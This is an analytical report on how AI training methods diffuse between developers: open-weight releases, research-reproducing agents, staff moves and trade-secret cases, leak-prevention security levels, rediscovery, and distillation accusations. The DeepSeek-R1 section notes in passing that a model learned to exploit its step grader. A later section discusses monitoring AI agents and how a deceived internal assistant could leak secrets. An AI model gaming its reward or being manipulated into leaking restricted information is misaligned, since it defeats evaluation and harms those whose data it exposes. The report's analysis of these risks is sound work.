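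Policy on open weights has been much less consistent. Jordamøn (2026) traces Alibaba's turn towards closed models to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. By April 2026, Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* described a retreat at both companies. Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models but released smaller ones, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It then released the weights of its next flagship, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. Alibaba closed its flagship again in November, but Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that it promised smaller open versions of Qwen4-Max soon.

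Meta has changed direction as well. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay in favour of openness (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Three weeks later the company would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it opened a different version of Muse Spark, days after launching Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed.

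These reversals look like business decisions, and either company could change its mind again with its next model. Releases matter more for diffusion than later decisions to keep models closed, because when a company withholds a new flagship, everything it has already released stays in circulation.

### Agents that reproduce research

If AI agents can turn a paper into working software, publishing an idea becomes almost the same as publishing the code. Researchers have built several tests of this ability.

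In CORE-Bench, a test that a Princeton group released in September 2024, an agent gets the code and data behind a paper and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At first, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after the group corrected some grading errors, and one of the creators declared the test solved.

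PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is much harder because the agent has to write the code itself from the paper. It covers 20 machine-learning papers and splits them into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent scored 21%. People with machine-learning PhDs reached 41% on a subset of three papers after 48 hours. A few months later, researchers at Meta asked agents to reproduce 19 successive records from the contest to train a small model quickly. The agents struggled even when they had detailed descriptions of what to change.

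Those two results are for models from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude Code had to find a useful method, Contra-Muon, as well as implement it. That resembles real diffusion between developers much more than a benchmark test does, though the experiment used only a small model.

Agents can also help with the engineering that follows. A method often needs new low-level code to run fast on a particular company's chips. In a test by Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours rewriting an attention routine for hardware it had not seen in training, and ran 432 trials of its code. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the result ran about ten times as fast as a standard reference version. A slow reference version would inflate that number, but a follower with unusual chips would still want this kind of help.

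Agents probably make published improvements spread faster, though these tests measure whether agents can reproduce work, not how soon companies adopt it. The gain is likely to be largest for methods that are cheap to try. If a company's agents can test every promising paper on a small model within days, the company doesn't have to wait for a model like R1 to show that a neglected paper matters. Agents can't remove the cost of the final training run, which was by far the largest expense in the GPT-3 projects.

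## How do improvements leave with staff, in conversation and through theft?

A developer that publishes nothing still employs people who know its methods, and any of them can resign. They know explicit secrets, such as code, settings and unpublished results, and they have general skills, such as a feel for when a training run is about to go wrong. Knowledge of what failed falls between the two and can be very valuable.

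Suppose a company has ten plausible ways to fix an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each costs $1 million to test. A team starting from nothing needs 5.5 tests on average. If a new recruit remembers four that failed at her last job, the average falls to 3.5. She saves her new employer $2 million on average without mentioning anything her old employer uses.

### What the law protects

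Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses it in breach of a duty. Deliberate theft can also be a crime. But anyone may use a method they discovered independently or worked out by examining a product, and employees may use their general skills in a new job.

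A list of failed experiments can in principle be a trade secret. But to enforce it, the former employer would have to show that a competitor skipped an experiment because of the list, and a skipped experiment leaves very little evidence.

Employers in many places avoid these difficulties with a non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has expressly covered clauses signed in other states. Some other states also let a judge keep someone out of a job because they would inevitably use their former employer's secrets in it, but California's courts don't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so they generally can't stop a departing researcher from joining a competitor right away, though they can forbid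 her to take files or reveal secrets.

### Who has moved, and what it was worth

Prominent researchers often move between developers. In 2025, Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its own laboratory, but several soon left, some for OpenAI.

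Researchers don't change employers only for pay. Axios also mentions access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, and a worry that researchers will lose their bargaining power once AI systems do more of the research. That worry gives them a reason to move while companies will still pay a lot for their knowledge.

It's easy to see who moved and very hard to see which methods moved with them. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure the benefit indirectly, by checking whether companies become more productive when they hire AI workers from businesses that have invested heavily in AI. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among over 16,000 US companies. They then estimated a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard equation for a company's output, which in its basic form is

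Y = A × K^α × L^β

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A covers everything else that makes a company productive. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and labour. If two companies have the same capital and labour, the one that produces more has a higher A. The study in effect tested whether a company's A rises with the AI investments of the companies it hires from.

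After accounting for the number of workers, the benefit from hiring these recruits was two to three times as large as the equivalent benefit from hiring other information technology staff. But it depended heavily on where the recruits had worked before. They brought large gains if they came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, and little otherwise. Wang and colleagues think such companies produce generalists, who carry a wider range of knowledge with them.

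A successful company might attract more AI workers, in which case hiring would be a result of productivity and not a cause. The main result held when the study accounted for this possibility by using differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete clauses. These differences affect hiring but have less obvious effects on productivity.

The study is decent evidence that AI knowledge moves with people, but it can't show how much a frontier developer loses when a researcher leaves. Very few of the 16,000 companies could have been frontier developers, the data end in 2023, and a company's productivity differs from the capability of its models. The equation also can't separate stolen secrets from ordinary skill. If the pattern holds at frontier developers, their former staff should be unusually useful to competitors, because these companies experiment constantly.

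### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Copying files is riskier for an employee than relying on memory, because copying leaves a record. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Most of this was infrastructure, though the software is fairly close to an algorithmic improvement.

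While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then set up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of sufficient evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the trade secret convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized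 and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*) reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

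The thief in this case was feeble and disorganised but still uploaded files for eleven months, so a careful one could probably do better. The thief was sentenced more than four years after the first uploads, by which time many training methods would have gone out of date. The sentence may deter the next thief, but it can't make a method secret again once a competitor has read about it.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

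A company that hires a competitor's staff is much harder to hold liable than an employee who copies files. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code.

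Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but it hadn't identified any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again in March with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li, including a presentation he gave during recruitment. In June, Lin dismissed this version too and did not allow another. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that if it counted as encouraging theft, employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked.

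She also found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. A California court similarly held in 2010 that possessing a trade secret without using it does not violate trade secret law, as Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains.

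Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. In its commentary *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be among the hardest questions in such cases. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, and an outsider can seldom tell from those numbers which training method produced it, let alone who thought of the method first.

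xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in July 2026. OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. The separate suit against Li was still going on in June, as was an FBI investigation, according to Heise's *AI secrets*.

Apple sued OpenAI over hardware secrets in the same month as xAI's appeal. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates from Apple to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. If Apple can prove its allegation, it will have evidence that OpenAI encouraged people to take secrets, which xAI did not have.

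Both the Ding case and the xAI case began with allegations that someone had copied confidential material. Courts have much weaker grounds for acting against a researcher who copies nothing but makes better choices in her next job because of what she learned, so a developer in California has to prevent most leaks itself.

### What it would take to prevent leaks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what preventing leaks would require. They list 44 routes by which a method can leak. Some are technical, such as attacks on computer systems, while others exploit people or weak procedures. The list draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, follow-up interviews and a literature search. The workshop involved 20 experts on AI and security, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time.

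The experts judged the human routes highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. An attacker may cultivate an employee as a source, but a researcher can also unintentionally give away an important idea in a conference talk or casual conversation, and software can't prevent that. The ratings combine yes-or-no judgments from a small group, so they indicate which routes the experts consider practical, not how often each one leads to a leak.

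The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and computer only the information needed for a particular job. The report defines five security levels, and compartments become stricter from the second level upwards. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that RAND defined in a 2024 report on protecting weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it asks of a company | Effect on daily work |
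|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Security fundamentals | Minimal |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice and the first compartments | Minimal |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but possible in an ordinary company |
| 4 and 5 | Leading state agencies, including their top-priority operations at level 5 | Isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, suppliers kept in separate compartments, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the whole organisation operates |

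Frontier developers can probably start on the measures in levels 1 to 3 now, and some may already have the first two levels in place. Levels 4 and 5 restrict people as well as computers. A researcher with a puzzling result can normally ask whoever is likely to understand it. At those levels, she might first have to check whether a colleague is allowed to hear about it, and she could not discuss it with friends at another company.

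Separating a company's researchers into compartments could slow research considerably, since researchers make much of their progress by combining each other's ideas. In the programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, participants set fewer than half as many records while the leading solutions were hidden as when they were visible. A company would face the same kind of slowdown, though it might be smaller because colleagues in separate compartments would still share some information.

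Protecting weights interferes less with research than protecting methods does, since a company can keep weights in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for a company to choose a higher security level for its weights than for its methods, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Protecting methods also requires protecting the models built with them, since someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to build it.

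A company might not be able to reach the top two levels alone. It can check references and criminal records, but it lacks a government's intelligence about foreign agents and its system for vetting people who handle state secrets. The report says some measures might need government help, and it advises companies that expect to need such measures to start planning buildings, vetting and supplier checks early. Some proposals would go further and put the leading laboratories under state-level secrecy.

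Compartments also limit what someone who resigns can pass on, because each person knows only part of the work. But some people have to combine the parts into a working model, and they will know a great deal.

### Would AI researchers keep secrets better?

AI agents don't change jobs or discuss their work socially. If they do most of the research, fewer people will need to know the methods, and improvements might largely stop spreading through the human routes that worried RAND's experts. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the best case for this.

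The essay imagines a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. He can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and knows that his superiors monitor every conversation. Few companies could treat employees this way, and doing so would probably ruin the employees' work. Similar measures are easy to apply to AI systems. A company can keep an agent on its own computers, record everything the agent reads and writes, and erase its memory after each task. A very small team of scientists could then direct thousands of agents, while other AI systems monitored the remaining staff's computers for attempts to leak information.

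The essay is mainly about whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which automated research makes AI capability grow extremely fast. It describes hiding one as somewhat unlikely but plausible. The objections it discusses include that huge data centres are visible from space and that companies need to impress investors. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could hide rapid progress, but they matter much less for hiding a method. For example, a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal the training method used there.

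Automation will probably reduce casual leaks, but this argument applies best to a company with hardly any human researchers, and no frontier developer is close to that yet. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed in 2026, and they can't do that usefully without understanding what the agents are doing.

If a dozen scientists direct all the research, however, each may know most of the recipe, whereas compartmentalisation would give each only a part. A competitor would then have a strong reason to hire one of them. The essay suggests moving the researchers whom AI replaces to other teams, partly so that their departure doesn't attract attention. In California, these researchers could take their knowledge to a competitor instead.

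Internal AI tools could weaken the compartments too. An assistant is most useful when it can search all of a company's code, documents and messages, but that gives it access to far more than most of its users are allowed to see. The essay proposes assistants that grant employees extra access when a task requires it, and expects this to be cheap and reliable, but gives no evidence that it would be reliable. If the assistant misjudges a request, or someone deceives it, it could summarise another team's secret work in seconds, whereas a human colleague would probably wonder why a stranger was asking.

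Automation also puts more knowledge into writing. Human researchers keep much of what they learn from failures in their heads, and forget some of it. The agents in Prime Intellect's contest left notes and logs of about 10,000 runs. A company has a good reason to keep such records, because without them its agents would repeat old mistakes. Anyone who copied the files would get a fuller account of what failed than any departing employee could give.

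The most serious leak would be the theft of the weights of AI systems that do research. A thief could run as many copies as his computers allow and put them to work on his own models, whereas a competitor that hires a scientist gains only one person. The essay warns that a hostile state with enough computing power could use such a theft to catch up with the leader quickly. If the developer had trained the stolen model on its internal code and documents, the thief might also learn some of the developer's methods from it.

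Automating research could still make leaks rarer, because a file of weights is easier to guard than a thousand employees. But a single theft could then give the thief both a developer's methods and the AI model that discovered them.

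## How can rivals copy an improvement that was never disclosed?

A company that publishes nothing and loses no staff still has to show customers what its models can do. Once competitors know that something is possible, they can look for their own way to do it, which is called rediscovery. They can also train their own models on answers from the company's model, which is called distillation.

### Knowing that it works

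Suppose trying to build a new kind of model would cost a company $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million. If its researchers put the chance of success at 10%, the attempt is worth $10 million on average, so the company doesn't try. Then a competitor demonstrates a working version, and the researchers raise their estimate to 50%. The attempt is now worth $50 million on average, even though nobody has learned how the competitor did it.

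Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are a well-documented case. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but it didn't disclose the training method itself. It also hid most of the reasoning, showing users the final answer and a brief summary of the steps. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes that summary as possibly untrustworthy.

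DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. The next day, Lambert called it a true replication of o1 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests that o1 was still slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

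DeepSeek had to work out a good deal for itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe some of the choices that mattered:

- **What to reward.** Grading each step of the reasoning seemed sensible, but the team found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They used simple rules instead, such as checking the final answer to a maths problem or running code against tests.
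- **How large a model to start from.** Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and didn't improve. The method worked from 32 billion parameters upwards.
- **Whether to begin with human examples.** An early version, R1-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the team added several thousand readable examples and more rounds of training.

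When o1 appeared in September 2024, DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. Epoch AI thinks the company developed most of the other ingredients gradually during 2024. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model fairly soon even without o1, so nobody can say how much time seeing o1 saved it.

The four months are also an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery takes. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working within about two weeks of the announcement. If that's true, a well-equipped competitor needed little more than the announcement to reproduce the improvement.

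### Did R1 copy o1's answers?

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If it did, R1 was partly distilled from those models.

Guo and colleagues say they trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of this training. They also applied reinforcement learning to a small open model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's answers. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

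That experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without training on o1's outputs. It can't show what went into R1, and outsiders mostly have to rely on DeepSeek's account of that.

### What the rediscovery cost

Epoch AI estimated R1's computing power from DeepSeek's papers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took

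6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At $2 an hour for each processor, that cost about $5.3 million. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning that followed took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million, but warned that it had to guess how many answers the model produced for each training step. It assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but DeepSeek later disclosed that the number was 512. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports that DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 processors. Epoch AI's estimate for this phase was therefore too high, but the total changes little because the base model accounts for most of it.

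Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times its total for R1. It calls this a speculative guess, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training took little compute by comparison. Both totals also leave out failed experiments, where knowing that something works should save the most compute. The tenfold difference is therefore weak evidence of how much o1's example helped DeepSeek.

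### AlphaFold 2

Rediscovery had already happened outside language models. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Before DeepMind published its paper, other scientists knew that the system compared related protein sequences, used attention, and produced the shape with a single network, but they didn't know its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

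A small academic team built a system called RoseTTAFold from that outline within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The two papers came out on the same day, 15 July 2021, so the academics couldn't have used DeepMind's. Epoch AI read the accuracy scores off a published chart, on which RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. It also estimates, very roughly, that RoseTTAFold used half as much computing power as AlphaFold 2.

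The outline was enough to reproduce most of DeepMind's result. The ten-point shortfall probably came partly from details DeepMind had kept private, though the smaller budget could also have contributed.

Trade secret law allows rivals to rediscover an improvement on their own. A company could prevent this only by hiding that it has a new capability, and then it couldn't sell that capability.

### How distillation works

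In distillation, the stronger model is the "teacher" and the model that learns from it is the "student". The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer filters the answers. A program can check maths and code automatically, and the developer throws out wrong, unreadable or repetitive answers.
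4. The developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answers, one token at a time.

In the last step, training lowers the student's average error on the teacher's text:

error = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(y_t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, y_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the student assigned to that token, given the question and the answer so far. A token that the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. A student with a low error writes much as the teacher would.

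Researchers originally used the word "distillation" for training in which the student also learns the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it *didn't* write. Customers of a commercial model don't normally see all of those probabilities. Epoch AI states that DeepSeek used them when it distilled R1 into smaller models, but Guo and colleagues describe plain training on 800,000 examples of text. A competitor who sees only a model's text can therefore distil it too.

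### What passes to the student

DeepSeek used those examples to train open models from Alibaba and Meta, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows results for the models trained from Alibaba's Qwen. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems that most of these models score higher on than AIME, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
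|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of distillation | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

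The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, while the smallest kept only 19%. A small model can apparently learn how to work through maths problems, but it has less room for scientific facts.

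Distillation also worked much better than training the 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, which took more than 10,000 training steps and gave lower scores on every test. A developer with access to a strong teacher model therefore has little reason to repeat the teacher's training on a small model.

The student doesn't receive the teacher's training recipe. R1's answers don't reveal GRPO's equation, DeepSeek's scoring rules, or the small models that failed. A competitor who has only the answers gets a better model but doesn't learn a better way to train the next one, so it has to collect new answers when the teacher improves.

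A developer can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, or to write practice problems for it, and then train its model with reinforcement learning. Its model isn't copying text in that case, so the stronger model's answers don't limit it in the same way. But the developer needs a working reinforcement learning system of its own.

### How much computing power it saves

Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad capability with several times less computing power. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

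- To match the R1 students on GPQA without distillation, a developer would need several times as much computing power for the main phase of training. To match them on MATH, it would need hundreds of times as much or more. When the saving varies this much between two tests, neither is a good guide to the general case.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers used other techniques as well as distillation, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit.
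- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

These comparisons measure computing power, text and model size, which aren't interchangeable. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of ability, or that distillation alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

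The saving also depends on someone else having paid for the teacher model. Distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level that another developer has already reached, which is different from making it cheaper to advance the whole field.

A fairly small collection of good reasoning can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoning model. The 800,000 R1 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data. That so little text is enough explains why OpenAI would hide o1's reasoning.

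### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

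SCSP, an American think-tank that wants stronger action against adversarial distillation, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified these counts. The counts also imply very different amounts of training data. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens or more, plenty to improve a model. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to train the R1 students. That might have improved a few particular skills but could hardly account for a whole model.

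The US government had taken up the accusation by April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

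The agencies list Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 only in late September 2025. DeepSeek did release updated versions of both its models, which could explain Claude 3.7 but not Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may only have the dates wrong, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on their account of R1 without other evidence.

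China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the US not to make unfounded accusations, and that four of the companies didn't immediately respond to questions. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

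The Commerce Ministry is right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate and widely used. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's reply doesn't address.

### What the Chinese documents show

In November, Reuters journalists added evidence that doesn't depend on either government. They reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

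Some researchers openly described using OpenAI's models to produce training data. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, having a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and training one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query.

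The documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but they provide much less evidence of how much the best Chinese models depend on it. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

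The timing fits the second view somewhat better. SCSP's approximate figures show the gap on Epoch AI's capability index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies date every company's campaign except DeepSeek's to mid-2025 or later. Those later campaigns can't have caused the earlier narrowing, though developers could have been distilling American models before anyone noticed. The gap might also have grown faster without the later campaigns.

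A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without the American answers. Nobody has publicly reported doing this.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in September, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. That would follow for a company that only distilled. But DeepSeek also developed GRPO, which Microsoft and Mistral later used, and a company that has caught up through distillation can then add ideas of its own. The Shanghai researchers warned, more modestly, that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

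### Is it illegal?

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a customer who does this without permission may be breaching their contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and an American company could find it hard to enforce one against a developer in China.

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Their Chinese counterparts were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Even if the two sides agreed to act against theft, they could still disagree about which cases qualify. A trade secret claim would be difficult because a company sends its model's answers to every paying customer, and the law lets people learn from a product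 by examining it. The company's case would be stronger if the answers were obtained under a false identity, which might count as improper means.

The US government could act without settling any of this. An article in Just Security, an online journal about national security law, proposes escalating measures, including a new sanctions order and adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American businesses can export to them. These might deter companies that need American chips or customers, but they wouldn't remove what the companies' models have already learned.

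### What developers can do about it

Developers can defend themselves by checking who their customers are, looking for patterns of use that suggest someone is collecting training data, and sharing warnings with other companies. They can also make the answers less useful for training. The American agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic is working on safeguards that it hopes won't make Claude worse for honest customers.

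That last condition may be hard to meet. A business that sends thousands of similar questions for an ordinary reason can look a lot like a distiller, and if the developer mistakes it for one, the business will get worse answers without knowing why. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for all users to see where the model went wrong.

The surest defence is to keep the best models from the public or offer them only to selected customers, which means giving up much of the revenue. Even that protects only the lead over models that are already available. Account checks at OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop anyone from downloading R1 and newer open models, running them on their own computers and collecting as many answers as they like, with the full reasoning.

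## How far behind are the followers, and what holds them back?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different ages on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

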